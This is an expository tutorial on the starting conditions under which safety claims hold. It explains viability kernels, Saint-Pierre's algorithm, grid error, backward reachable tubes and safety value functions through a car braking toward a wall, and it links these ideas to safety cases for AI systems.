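# The starting conditions under which an AI system's safety claims hold

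## What it means for a safety claim to hold from a starting condition

A safety claim is a statement that a system will not cause a specified harm. Such claims nearly always depend on conditions. For example, a lift is safe only up to its rated load. For an AI system, the conditions include its state when it begins a task, the people and software around it, and the safeguards in place. If any of these changes, the claim may no longer apply, even if the tests supporting it were sound.

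Several fields specify such conditions. In control theory, the study of how to steer systems that change over time, they are the set of starting points from which a system provably stays safe. Engineers of automated vehicles state the roads, speeds and weather for which they designed the vehicle. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to argue in writing that a model is safe in the setting where they deploy it. Control theorists have the most exact vocabulary, which we can introduce with the example of a single car.

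### A car and a wall

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) teaches the subject with the example of a car driving straight at a wall. It describes the situation with only two numbers, the car's distance from the wall and its speed. Together these form the *state*, the variables that, with future inputs, determine how a system evolves. Distance alone would not be enough, because a car parked ten metres from the wall and a car passing the same spot at motorway speed have very different futures.

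The *dynamics* are the rule for how the state changes. Speed reduces the distance, and braking reduces the speed. The *policy* is the rule the driver, human or software, uses to choose how hard to brake in each state. A *disturbance* is an input that the driver does not choose, such as a slope or a gust of wind. The *failure set* contains the states that count as harm, here every state in which the car has reached the wall. All the other states make up the *constraint set*, where the car has to stay.

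People choose which states go in the failure set. In another example from Hobbs and colleagues, two aircraft fly in formation and any separation under 30 metres counts as failure, even if the aircraft have not collided. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) send a small vehicle round a race track and forbid both contact with the track's edge and speeds below 0.1 metres per second, so the vehicle cannot stay safe by parking. Without the speed rule, more starting points would be safe for the same vehicle on the same track.

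The choice of state needs as much care. If the brakes weaken when they get hot, brake temperature belongs in the state, and a guarantee worked out from distance and speed alone may be wrong. Hobbs and colleagues state that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system departs significantly from that model.

Now suppose the brakes can slow the car by at most 8 metres per second each second. A car at speed *v* with deceleration *a* takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop and averages half its initial speed on the way, so it covers *v*²/(2*a*) metres. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h) with full braking, that is 25 metres.

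A car 24 metres from the wall at that speed has touched nothing, and an inspector who looked only for damage would find none, but it will hit the wall whatever the driver does. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, calls a vehicle in this state "doomed". *Inevitable collision states*, the paper that introduced the idea to robotics, uses its title as the name for such states. Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019), in *A Learnable Safety Measure*, call them "unviable", which is the better word when the harm is not a collision.

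The doomed region grows with the square of the speed. It reaches about 6 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second and 56 metres at 30. In the maps that Wang and colleagues computed for their race track, the safe area also shrinks away from the edges as the vehicle goes faster. LaValle gives the example of a small aircraft that flies into a cave with a complicated network of corridors, where there may be no action that avoids a crash. If so, every state inside the cave is doomed, and so is every state outside it from which the aircraft can no longer avoid flying in.

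Nearness to harm is therefore a poor guide to safety. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) points out that a rule based only on distance to an obstacle may allow states that later lead to a collision, while interfering with states that were never at risk. For example, such a rule could interfere with a car that is one metre from a wall but driving away from it.

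Checking for future collisions helps only if the planner looks far enough ahead. From 24 metres under full braking, the car reaches the wall after two seconds, still moving at 4 metres per second. A planner that checks only the next 1.5 seconds finds no collision and accepts the state. Fraichard (2007), in *A Short Paper about Motion Safety*, concludes that a robot should in general reason over an unlimited future, but that when nothing else around it moves, looking ahead for as long as it needs to stop is enough.

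### Three questions about one starting point

A *safe starting set* is the set of starting conditions from which a stated safety claim holds. The question "Is the car safe from here?" can mean at least three things, and the size of the set depends on which is meant. In this example, the speed is fixed at 20 metres per second and only the distance varies.

Some policy can keep the car off the wall from 25 metres or more, since full braking is the best that any driver can do and it stops the car within that distance. This describes what the car and its surroundings permit, not whether anyone will actually brake.

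*Will the deployed policy keep the system safe?* Suppose that the car's software never brakes harder than 5 metres per second per second, to spare the passengers. The car then needs 40 metres to stop. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So, Serlin and colleagues, 2023) works with sets of states from which a given policy stays safe, and observes that a poor policy can yield a small set. Heim and colleagues describe a toy spaceship that can fall freely or fire its thrusters at either of two levels. At one height, only one of these three choices avoids a crash, so the spaceship survives from there only if its policy makes that choice.

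A safety claim can require the deployed policy to stay safe whatever the surroundings do. A downhill slope of one in ten reduces braking by about 1 metre per second per second. If the road might slope that much and nobody knows beforehand, the software can be designed around a deceleration of only 4 metres per second per second, and it must allow 50 metres to stop. Engineers handle this by assuming the worst disturbance within stated bounds, as if an opponent had chosen it. The arithmetic is the same whether the disturbance comes from a slope, a pedestrian or a real attacker.

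So the safe starting set begins at 25, 40 or 50 metres from the wall, depending on the question. A stricter question can't enlarge the set, because a policy that copes with every permitted slope also copes with a level road, and if the deployed policy stops the car in time, then some policy does. A further question is whether *some* policy could cope with every permitted slope. Full braking can, from just under 29 metres, and control theorists have a separate name and formal definition for that set too.

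Whether an aircraft recovers from a dangerous state can depend on the policy controlling it. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that an automatic system, which the jets had carried for less than two years, detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Some policy could therefore save the aircraft from that dive, even though the unconscious pilot could not. The system was a *safety filter*, a monitor paired with a fallback policy that overrides dangerous actions. By installing it, engineers had changed the deployed policy from a pilot alone to a pilot with a safety filter, which could recover from the same state.

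The surroundings can also leave a policy with no safe starting state. Fraichard replaces the fixed obstacle with one that moves towards the vehicle at speed *w*. To stay clear, the vehicle has to brake and then reverse until it matches the obstacle's speed, which requires a starting gap of (*v* + *w*)²/2*a* metres. With full braking and an obstacle approaching at 5 metres per second, that is 39 metres. A car whose policy is to stop and stay put has no safe distance if the obstacle keeps coming, so its safe starting set is empty. Fraichard found a similar policy in the automated carriers of warehouses and port terminals, which brake for an unexpected object whether or not it is moving, and he notes that collisions do happen.

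Requiring safety against everything may shrink the set of safe starting conditions until it is useless. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, explains that worst-case reasoning needs no accurate forecast of what others will do, so long as the assumed bounds hold, but that it is more conservative. In a dense crowd it can leave a robot with no permissible way forward, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. A worst-case safety claim depends heavily on its bounds. For example, it is false that the car is safe on any slope, because its brakes cannot hold it on a steep enough hill, but "safe on any slope up to one in ten" is still a strong claim.

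### Why a claim must say which question it answers

Specialists define safe sets differently. In their tutorial, Wang and colleagues call a set safe if, from every state in it, some permitted control keeps the system inside. Hobbs and colleagues hold that safety is a property of the system together with its controller and can't be defined without one. The car at 30 metres is in a safe set by the first definition, but not by the second while its gentle software is driving. Both usages are valid, but a reader who carries a result from the first to the second will wrongly conclude that the gentle software can keep the car safe, when only a better controller could.

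Starting outside the safe set can also mean different things: harm may be certain, it may be avoidable, or safety may just not be guaranteed. Closer than 25 metres, nothing can prevent a crash. Between 25 and 40 metres, the car will crash with the installed software, but a fallback that brakes harder would prevent the crash. Between 40 and 50 metres, the outcome depends on the slope, and the car may well stop in time.

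Claims about different starting conditions also need different evidence. Fraichard examined the collision avoidance methods of robot guides that had worked among museum and exhibition visitors, and of an automated wheelchair tested in a crowded railway station. All these robots had run for a significant time without noticeable collision problems. But every method either treated moving people as stationary or ignored collisions beyond a fixed time, so none could guarantee safety among moving people. Fraichard conjectured that there were no collisions only because people took care to avoid the robots, and that the result could have been different among blind people.

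Fraichard offers no experiment to support this conjecture, but it does fit the facts. The record was good evidence that the robots were safe among attentive, sighted visitors, but weak evidence that they would be safe among people who could not or would not step aside. The visitors' cooperation was a condition of safety that nobody had written down, and Fraichard complains that the conditions under which such methods work are hardly ever stated. Some methods do have an explicit condition. Derajić describes a family of methods for groups of robots whose safety guarantee requires every agent to follow the same avoidance rule, which pedestrians and human drivers do not follow.

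An AI developer who has observed a model only among ordinary users doesn't have enough evidence to call it safe against determined attackers. Even if the tests are excellent, they measure only how the deployed policy behaves when no one is attacking it.

### Safety cases and operational design domains

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe "for a given application in a given operating environment" (quoted in Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Their paper, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries then adopted them, including car making, healthcare and high-rise building, and since 2024 they have attracted wide interest as a tool for frontier AI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both mention them in their safety frameworks. The definition ties the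 safety claim to an application and an environment, but whoever writes the case decides how precisely to describe them.

An *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the declared set of operating conditions under which an automated system is designed to work. The term comes from driving automation, where it typically covers types of road, geographic area, speed range, weather and time of day. Engineers now also use it for ships, trains and farm robots. When Waymo began offering driverless taxi rides in 2020, it offered them only within limited areas. Manufacturers use an ODD to state a system's limits, but stating them is not the same as calculating the states from which the system can stay safe. A car can be on a permitted road, in permitted weather and at a permitted speed, and still be too close to a wall 24 metres away to avoid hitting it.

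### The question for AI systems

If the conditions that an AI safety claim covers can be characterized as a set of states, as control theory does for the car, a developer could in principle say exactly where the claim holds, under which policy, and against which disturbances. This is harder for AI systems than for the car, whose state is two numbers, whose dynamics are school physics, and for which everyone agrees on what counts as hitting the wall. For a language model that answers the public, or an AI agent that runs commands on a company's computers, the developer would first have to work out the state, the dynamics, and what counts as failure.

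A system can leave the set of starting conditions without any visible sign. No line on the road marks the 40-metre point, and the car looks and feels the same after passing it. But if the car passes that point at 20 metres per second before the software starts to brake, the claim that the software will stop it no longer holds. Somebody or something has to detect this, and there has to be a fallback that still works from there.

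## Viability kernels and how they are computed

The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which at least one choice of actions keeps the system in the constraint set forever. School physics gives a simple formula for the safe distance between a car and a wall, but such formulas are rarely available for systems like a fishery or a running robot, so control theorists compute the kernel from a model of how the system changes over time.

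Jean-Pierre Aubin introduced the viability kernel at a 1985 meeting in honour of the mathematician Ky Fan, according to *The Viability Kernel Algorithm for Computing Value Functions* (Aubin and Frankowska, 1995). The original motivation came from economics and biology. *Viability Theory* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011) also applies the concept to aircraft landing, an underwater vehicle and the management of renewable resources.

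### Viability, invariance and robust kernels

Suppose that at each time step the controller chooses a control *u*, and the system moves from state *x* to state *f*(*x*, *u*). Let *F*(*x*) be the set of states the system can reach from *x* in one step. Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, call a set *D* a viability domain if, for every *x* in *D*, *F*(*x*) contains at least one member of *D*. If the system starts in *D*, the controller can therefore always keep it there. The viability kernel of a constraint set *K* is the largest closed viability domain inside *K*, where "closed" means that the set includes its boundary.

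A parked car's state is a viability domain by itself, since the car can stay where it is. Every state in a viability domain is safe, but there may be many more safe states outside it. According to *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011), the kernel is the union of all viability domains, so each domain approximates it from below.

The *invariance kernel* is stricter than the viability kernel. *Smallest Lyapunov Functions of Differential Inclusions* (Aubin, 1988) defines it as the largest closed subset of *K* that the system cannot leave, whatever the controls do. For a car whose driver can only coast or brake, it contains only the stationary states, because any moving car could coast into the wall. This is the right set for a safety claim that assumes nothing about the policy except which actions it can take.

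The *robust kernel*, or discriminating kernel, allows for disturbances. A state belongs to it if, for every allowed disturbance, the controller has some control that keeps the system in the kernel. Liniger and Lygeros point out that this definition lets the controller know the current disturbance before it acts. Suppose a car can take either of two lanes and a pedestrian may step into either. A driver who sees which lane the pedestrian enters can swerve into the other, but if the driver has to choose first, the pedestrian may step into the chosen lane. Control theorists use a different set, the leadership kernel, for a controller that must act before knowing the disturbance. A claim of robust safety should therefore state what the controller knows when it acts.

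### The tangency condition

Real cars move continuously and have no "next state", so Aubin's theory uses a condition on the directions in which the state can move. The condition applies only at the boundary of a set, because a system in the interior cannot leave at once. At each boundary point, at least one allowed velocity must point into the set or along its edge. Velocity here means the rate of change of the whole state, which for the car includes the rates of change of both distance and speed.

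In *Viability Theory*, Aubin (1991) writes this *tangency condition* as *F*(*x*) ∩ *T*(*x*) ≠ ∅ for every *x* in *K*. *F*(*x*) now stands for the set of velocities that the controls allow at *x*. *T*(*x*), the contingent cone, is the set of directions in which the system can move from *x* without immediately leaving *K*. The condition therefore requires at least one allowed velocity to lie in the cone.

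A closed set that meets the condition everywhere is viable if the dynamics satisfy some regularity requirements. In Aubin's 1988 version, the allowed velocities at each state must form a closed, bounded and convex set, this set must not suddenly expand between neighbouring states, and speeds may grow at most in proportion to the size of the state. For invariance, every allowed velocity must meet the condition, not just one.

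For a system with a single possible velocity at each state, *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach* gives an equivalent test: the velocity must have no component along any outward normal of the set. It also shows that if the kernel of a bounded constraint set is empty, the system must eventually leave the set, but some starting states let it stay for a finite maximum time. A designer could still promise safety for that long from those states.

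### The kernel of a braking car

A car at speed *v* with maximum deceleration *a* needs at least *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop. At distance *d* from a fixed obstacle, it can stay safe only if that stopping distance is no more than *d*. So the viability kernel consists of the states with

*v*² ≤ 2*ad*.

When the two sides are equal, the car stops with its bumper just touching the obstacle. This counts as safe because the theory uses closed sets.

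At 24 metres per second (86 km/h), the car needs 48 metres to stop on a dry road, where braking slows it by 6 metres per second every second. On a wet road, where braking slows it by only 3, it needs 96 metres. At this speed, a car 70 metres from the obstacle is therefore inside the kernel for a dry road but outside the kernel for a wet one. If sensors can measure the grip, and it stays the same, the designer can add grip to the state and use whichever distance applies. Otherwise the designer has to treat grip as a disturbance and use the robust kernel, which at this speed requires at least 96 metres even when the road is dry.

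The tangency condition gives the same curve. At the edge of the constraint set, where *d* = 0, a moving car is still going forwards, so every allowed velocity points out of the set and the set is not viable. On the curve *v*² = 2*ad*, braking at a rate *b* changes *v*² − 2*ad* at the rate 2*v*(*a* − *b*). This rate is zero under full braking, which keeps the car on the kernel's edge, and positive under any weaker braking, which takes the car out of the kernel.

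A car on that curve can't regain a margin before it reaches the obstacle. *VBOC* (La Rocca, Saveriano and Del Prete, 2023), a paper on robot arms, proves more generally that a system on the boundary of its viability kernel can't return to the interior until it has reached the boundary of the constraint set.

### Saint-Pierre's algorithm

When no formula is available, a computer can find the kernel by elimination. The usual method is named after Patrick Saint-Pierre, one of Aubin's collaborators, who published it in 1994.

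1. Let *K*₀ be the constraint set.
2. Go through the states of *K*ₙ and keep those from which some control leads to a state in *K*ₙ. The states that remain form *K*ₙ₊₁.
3. Repeat until a round removes nothing. What is left is the viability kernel.

*K*ₙ contains the states from which the system can avoid failure for at least *n* steps. The example below has eight states, and state 8 is failure. The controller chooses among the moves in the second column.

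| State | Possible next states | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | in the kernel |
| 2 | 1 or 3 | in the kernel |
| 3 | 2 or 5 | in the kernel |
| 4 | 1 | in the kernel |
| 5 | 6 or 7 | removed in round 3 |
| 6 | 7 | removed in round 2 |
| 7 | 8 | removed in round 1 |
| 8 | none | failure |

*K*₀ contains states 1 to 7. Round 1 removes state 7, whose only move leads to failure. Round 2 removes state 6, whose only move leads to 7. State 5 remains after round 2 because 6 was still in *K*₁ and the algorithm checks only one step ahead. Round 3 removes state 5, since both of its moves now lead to removed states. Round 4 removes nothing, so the kernel is {1, 2, 3, 4}. Failure is unavoidable from state 5, even though it has two moves and is at least two steps from failure.

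For the invariance kernel, the algorithm keeps a state only if *every* move from it stays inside. It removes 7, then 5 and 6, then 3 because it has a move to 5, and then 2 because it has a move to 3. That leaves {1, 4}.

Suppose that a slip in state 3 can send the system to 5 when the controller aims for 2. The computation now removes state 3 as soon as it has removed 5, but it keeps state 2, from which the controller can move to 1. The robust kernel is therefore {1, 2, 4}. *Some Algorithms for Differential Games with Two Players and One Target* (Cardaliaguet, Quincampoix and Saint-Pierre, 1994) presents algorithms for this kind of contest between a controller and an opponent. These algorithms also shrink a set round by round, without calculating how any particular game would unfold.

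We can also test a deployed policy by deleting every move it never makes and running the algorithm again. If the policy always goes from 3 to 5, then 3 is unsafe under that policy, even though it belongs to the viability kernel.

With a time step of one second, the algorithm also recovers the braking distance on a dry road. A car travelling at 24 metres per second needs 21 metres to survive one second, 36 to survive two, 45 to survive three and 48 to survive four. After that the distance stops growing, because the car has stopped. Anyone who ended the computation after two rounds would wrongly classify 40 metres as safe, and a planner that looks only two seconds ahead makes the same mistake.

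*Ecosystem Viable Yields* notes that the intermediate sets approximate the kernel from above, and that the sequence has reached the kernel once it stops changing. If the car's top speed is 30 metres per second, this takes at most five rounds. Without a top speed, the rounds would never end, because the faster a car is going, the longer it needs to stop.

### Grid error

A car's distance and speed can take infinitely many values, so a program has to use a grid of sample points. The next state rarely lands exactly on one of these points, so Saint-Pierre's algorithm slightly enlarges the set of next states to count nearby grid points as reachable. Otherwise, the algorithm could discard viable states because they led between grid points.

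The enlargement can make the program count unsafe starting states as safe. Suppose grid points on the dry road are 10 metres apart, each step lasts one second, and any landing within 5 metres of a grid point can count as that point. The speeds 24, 18, 12, 6 and 0 are on the grid, so only distance needs rounding. From 40 metres at 24 metres per second, full braking brings the car to 19 metres, which counts as 20. From 20 metres at 18 metres per second, it reaches 5 metres, which may count as 10. From 10 metres at 12 metres per second, it reaches 1 metre, which counts as 0. The last step takes it 3 metres past the obstacle, which also counts as 0, so the program classifies the car as safe from 40 metres. A real car that brakes fully from there hits the obstacle at almost 10 metres per second.

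*From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) notes that the computed kernel generally contains points outside the true kernel, and that their proportion falls as the grid gets finer. In *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025) warn that at any finite resolution the computed kernel may be neither an over-estimate nor an under-estimate, and may classify unsafe states as safe. This can happen because the algorithm works on a sample of points under enlarged dynamics. The enlargement adds points that don't belong in the kernel, and the sampling can miss points that do. A proof that the algorithm converges applies to the limit of ever finer grids, so it doesn't guarantee the result on any particular grid.

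Liniger and Lygeros remove the dangerous error by treating the rounding as a disturbance. They assume that an opponent can shift the state after each step by up to the largest possible rounding error, and they compute the robust kernel of that game. The result is an *inner approximation*, which lies wholly within the true kernel and so contains no unsafe states. It also covers the whole cell around each safe grid point, which is important because a real car's state is almost never exactly on a grid point. To bound the shift, the designer has to know how far apart two nearby states can move in one step.

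For the braking car, a simple version of this assumes that rounding may have put the car up to 5 metres closer to the obstacle at each step. On the 10-metre grid, the safe distance at 24 metres per second then rises from 40 metres to 80. With points 1 metre apart, the generous method gives 48 metres, the correct distance, and the cautious one gives 52. The extra distance needed to be certain of safety therefore depends heavily on how fine a grid the designer can compute.

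Liniger and Lygeros tried both methods on miniature race cars, about 10 centimetres long, on a track 37 centimetres wide. Their planning model had four state variables. A grid with points 4 centimetres apart had about 66 million points, and computing the ordinary kernel on it took five hours. Computing the cautious kernel on a finer grid of 157 million points took about 110 hours. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of variables. Once a kernel was computed, the planner could discard any path that left it, which cut median planning time from 44 milliseconds to about one.

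They also simulated about 23 laps with each controller and counted how many of the 10,000 time steps the car spent off the track. The count was 10 without a kernel. With the ordinary kernel it was 0 on the coarse grid and 3 on the fine one, and with the cautious kernel it was 1 on the coarse grid and 6 on the fine one. Liniger and Lygeros conclude from all their simulations and experiments that the cautious kernel makes driving safer but laps slightly slower. These counts do not support the claim about safety. The car probably still left the track in some runs with a kernel because the guarantee assumes that the planning model is exact, while the simulated car followed a fuller model with six state variables. An inner approximation protects against grid error, but it does not protect against this mismatch between the models.

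Tabbara and colleagues calculate a pessimistic and an optimistic bound for each grid cell. The whole cell is safe if the pessimistic bound is good enough, and unsafe if even the optimistic bound is bad, though the test for unsafe cells requires a finite list of controls. The program then splits the undecided cells and repeats the calculation, which concentrates the computation near the boundary. They tested the method on systems with up to five state variables.

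### Computing only the boundary

La Rocca and colleagues use a method called Viability-Boundary Optimal Control (VBOC), which computes points exactly on the boundary of a robot arm's kernel instead of searching the interior. They assume that a state is viable if and only if the arm can come to rest from it without exceeding its limits on joint angle, joint speed and motor torque.

The method fixes the joints' positions and direction of motion, and an optimisation program then searches for the highest speed from which the arm can still stop. For the braking car on a dry road, this would mean fixing the distance at 48 metres and obtaining 24 metres per second. La Rocca and colleagues prove that the resulting trajectory starts on the boundary even if the program finds only a local optimum, provided the arm is given enough time to stop. The program therefore extends the time until the speed it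 finds stops increasing. A further check identifies any later points on that trajectory that also lie on the boundary, so one optimisation can supply many data points.

A single top speed for each position and direction describes the kernel only if all lower speeds are safe too. La Rocca and colleagues prove that they are for any arm strong enough to hold itself up in every position, since such an arm can follow the same path more slowly. A small neural network can then learn the top safe speed from the boundary points alone, without examples of unsafe states.

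The VBOC paper compares its method with two others on simulated pendulums with one, two and three links. One is active learning, which trains a classifier on the most informative states. The other is a neural form of Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which works through value functions. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimated top speed, for joints with a speed limit of 10 radians per second. Errors are in the same unit.

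| Pendulum | State variables | VBOC | Active learning | Hamilton-Jacobi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link | 2 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Two links | 4 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Three links | 6 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 4.0 |

With three links, active learning took six hours to reach the accuracy that VBOC reached in under half an hour. The Hamilton-Jacobi method needed a very coarse grid to finish within six hours, so its last figure mostly reflects how much computation it requires.

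These results are good for speed and accuracy, but they are weaker evidence of safety. The error measure treats overestimates and underestimates equally, although only an overestimate classifies an unsafe state as safe. With three links, VBOC's error on new states was also about twice its error on the training data. La Rocca and colleagues acknowledge that a controller relying on the learned set has no general guarantee of staying safe, and that the computation the method requires still grows exponentially with the size of the system.

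### From safe states to safe actions

The kernel specifies a set of states but not which actions a controller should take in them. Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, therefore work with pairs of a state and an action. A pair is viable if the action leads to a state in the kernel. Their algorithm repeatedly discards pairs that lead outside the current set of states, then discards states that have no pairs left. The remaining states are the viability kernel. To stay safe from every state in the kernel, a policy must choose only viable pairs.

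Heim and Spröwitz applied this to two simple models of a running leg, one with a linear spring and one with a jointed leg that behaves like a nonlinear spring. The state was the height of the body at the top of each hop, and the action was the angle at which the leg would land. Both legs had the same viability kernel, but the jointed leg had many more viable pairs of state and action. It could therefore tolerate a less precise controller, which comparing the kernels alone would not have shown.

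Heim and colleagues turn this into a *safety measure*, the amount of viable action available in a state. For a finite list of actions, the measure is the number that keep the system in the kernel. For a continuous range, it is the size of the viable part.

In the braking example, suppose the driver chooses a deceleration between 0 and 6 and holds it for one second. At 24 metres per second and 80 metres from the obstacle, any choice keeps the car in the kernel, so the measure is 6. At 60 metres the driver has to brake at 2.8 or more, and the measure falls to about 3.2. At 48 metres the car is still in the kernel, but only full braking keeps it there, so the measure is zero.

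Heim and colleagues also designed a program that learns the measure by trial, without a model of the system. It uses a cautious estimate of the viable pairs to choose its next action and a more optimistic one to update what it has learned, so that an overly cautious early estimate does not permanently rule out good actions. In simulations of a hovering spaceship and a running leg, 8 per cent of the trials ended in failure while the program was learning. The method does not guarantee safety until the estimate has converged, and they recommend it only where failures are undesirable but not critical, as with small legged robots.

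## Backward reachable sets and the safety value function

Saint-Pierre's algorithm starts with every permitted state and removes those that lead to failure. Backward reachability starts from the failure set and identifies the states that lead into it. Both approaches can find the edge of the viability kernel, but the usual method for backward reachability also gives each state a number that measures how much margin the system has from there.

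### Reachable sets and tubes

A *backward reachable set* contains the states that lead into a given set at a stated time. A *backward reachable tube* contains the states that lead into it at any time up to that time. Mitchell warns in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* that researchers do not use the terms consistently. For example, *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) uses "backward reachable set" for what is here called a tube.

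The difference matters when a system can pass through the failure set and come out again. Suppose a drone flies down a narrow canyon at 10 metres per second towards a bank of smoke, which starts 100 metres ahead and is 10 metres deep. The drone can't stop or turn round, and being in the smoke counts as failure. It enters the smoke after 10 seconds and leaves after 11. Its starting state is in the 12-second tube but not in the 12-second backward reachable set, because the drone is in clear air again by then, so checking only the set would miss the failure.

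Checking the set for every possible time can still miss states from which every control takes the drone through the smoke. Suppose the drone can fly at any speed from 10 to 20 metres per second. At 20 it might be in the smoke between 5 and 5.5 seconds, and at 10 between 10 and 11 seconds. These intervals don't overlap, so there is no single time at which every control puts the drone in the smoke, even though every control takes it through the smoke at some time. Safety analysis therefore needs the tube. Mitchell proves that the tube always contains the sets for all the separate times, and that it may contain other states too when the question is about every control.

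### Targets, failures and the choice of control

Engineers compute backward reachable sets for two opposite purposes. Li, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Infinite-Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the backward reachable set as the states from which a controller can steer the system to a desired target, so being in the set is good. Being in it is bad when the target is replaced by a set of failure states. The meaning also depends on whether at least one control leads to the target or failure states, or every control does.

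| Given set | Some control reaches it | Every control reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Target, such as a parking bay | The system can get there | The system will get there whatever it does |
| Failure, such as a wall | Failure is possible | Failure is unavoidable |

A car 60 metres from a wall at 24 metres per second on a dry road is in the "some control" tube, because it would hit the wall if the driver coasted, but not in the "every control" tube, because full braking stops it in 48 metres. The states outside the "some control" tube form the invariance kernel, and those outside the "every control" tube form the viability kernel. *A Novel Unified Framework for Solving Reachability, Viability and Invariance Problems* (2021) notes that the smallest reachable set yields the largest invariant set, and the largest reachable set yields the smallest invariant set.

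Mitchell shows that working forwards from the starting states can prove that no control causes failure, but not that a safe control exists. In one of his examples, a point moves right at one unit per second and can also move up or down at up to one unit per second. It starts somewhere in a box 2 units wide and 4 high. An obstacle 8 units high, centred at the same height as the box, begins 3 units beyond it. From the middle of the box's right-hand edge, the point has only 3 seconds to move more than 4 units up or down, so it will hit the obstacle. But the forward "every control" tube ends 2 units past the box and never touches the obstacle. This tube contains only places that the point reaches from somewhere in the box whichever control it uses, and the starting point may differ from one control to another, whereas a safety claim has to fix the starting point before considering the controls.

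Working backwards gives the right answer here, but Mitchell finds that it is more likely to be numerically unstable. The instability is worst in systems whose trajectories converge over time, because those trajectories spread apart when followed backwards.

### When the tube is the complement of the viability kernel

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors*, state exactly how the backward reachable tube relates to the viability kernel. The tube contains every state from which some disturbance leads to failure under every control, with no time limit. If the constraint set is closed, the states outside the tube form the robust viability kernel. Without disturbances, they form the ordinary viability kernel.

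With a time limit, the states outside the tube can avoid failure for that long, but not necessarily longer. The same is true of the intermediate sets of Saint-Pierre's algorithm. Some papers also call these temporary safe sets "kernels". For instance, *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) defines a viability kernel for each time horizon. Readers should therefore check which horizon a computed kernel covers.

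A disturbance that reacts to the controller may be able to push a system at the edge of a closed safe set slightly outside it. Choi and colleagues therefore require only that the controller can keep the system within any chosen distance of the set, however small, for any chosen finite time.

### The safety value function and its recursion

The tube tells us whether failure is avoidable, but not by how much. For that, let *h*(*x*) be the margin to failure in state *x*, which is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. For the car, *h* can simply be the distance to the wall. The *safety value function* is the smallest margin along the best-controlled future:

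*V*(*x*) = sup over policies of the minimum over time of *h*(*x*ₜ),

where *x*ₜ is the state at time *t* and "sup" means the best value that policies can reach or approach. If *V* is negative, every policy leads to failure.

Value functions in reinforcement learning normally add up rewards over time, so a long stretch of good driving could make up for a crash. This can't happen when the value is a minimum over time, because a single failure makes it negative.

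For a system that moves in steps, *V* satisfies a recursion:

*V*(*x*) = min{*h*(*x*), max over *u* of *V*(*f*(*x*, *u*))}.

Here *f*(*x*, *u*) is the next state under control *u*. The worst moment of the future is either now or later, so the value *V*(*x*) is the smaller of the current margin, *h*(*x*), and the highest next-state value the controller can reach. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, call this the safety Bellman equation. A policy that always picks the control with the highest next-state value preserves the largest possible margin, even if that means braking fully for a wall 500 metres away. Engineers therefore often use *V* to check another policy's actions rather than to choose the actions.

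To compute *V*, a program can start with *V* = *h* and apply the recursion repeatedly. For the car at 60 metres and 24 metres per second on a dry road, with steps of one second, the value starts at 60 and falls to 39, 24, 15 and 12, where it stays. These are the car's distances from the wall at each second of full braking. After *n* rounds, the value is the best margin the car can keep over the next *n* seconds, and Saint-Pierre's algorithm keeps exactly the states whose value is still zero or more.

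Starting from *h* is important because the recursion has other solutions. For instance, if the margin never goes below −100, then *V* = −100 everywhere also satisfies it, but wrongly labels every state as doomed. Choi and colleagues list this lack of a unique solution among the drawbacks of the undiscounted value function.

Nakamura and colleagues follow earlier work in using a discount factor *γ*, a number slightly below 1, which makes the solution unique:

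*V*(*x*) = (1 − *γ*)*h*(*x*) + *γ* min{*h*(*x*), max over *u* of *V*(*f*(*x*, *u*))}.

Discounting gives some weight to the present margin even when the future is bad, which can be dangerous. A car 40 metres from the wall at 24 metres per second is 8 metres short of the distance it needs to stop, so its true value is −8. The formula gives −7.1 with *γ* = 0.99 but +0.4 with *γ* = 0.9, so a car that will hit the wall would appear safe. *γ* therefore has to be close enough to 1 for the system in question.

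Another form of discounting multiplies the margin at step *t* by *γ*ᵗ. Tabbara and colleagues point out that this gives every safe state a value of exactly zero, because the discounted margins shrink toward zero as *t* grows. They therefore use no discount when the task is only to avoid failure.

### The value function of the braking car

A car at distance *d* and speed *v*, with maximum deceleration *a*, is closest to the wall when it has stopped. Full braking uses *v*²/(2*a*) metres, so

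*V* = *d* − *v*²/(2*a*).

At 60 metres and 24 metres per second, the car needs 48 metres to stop on a dry road, so *V* is +12 metres, the distance it has to spare. On a wet road it needs 96 metres, so *V* is −36 metres, the distance it falls short. Setting *V* = 0 gives *v*² = 2*ad*, the edge of the viability kernel.

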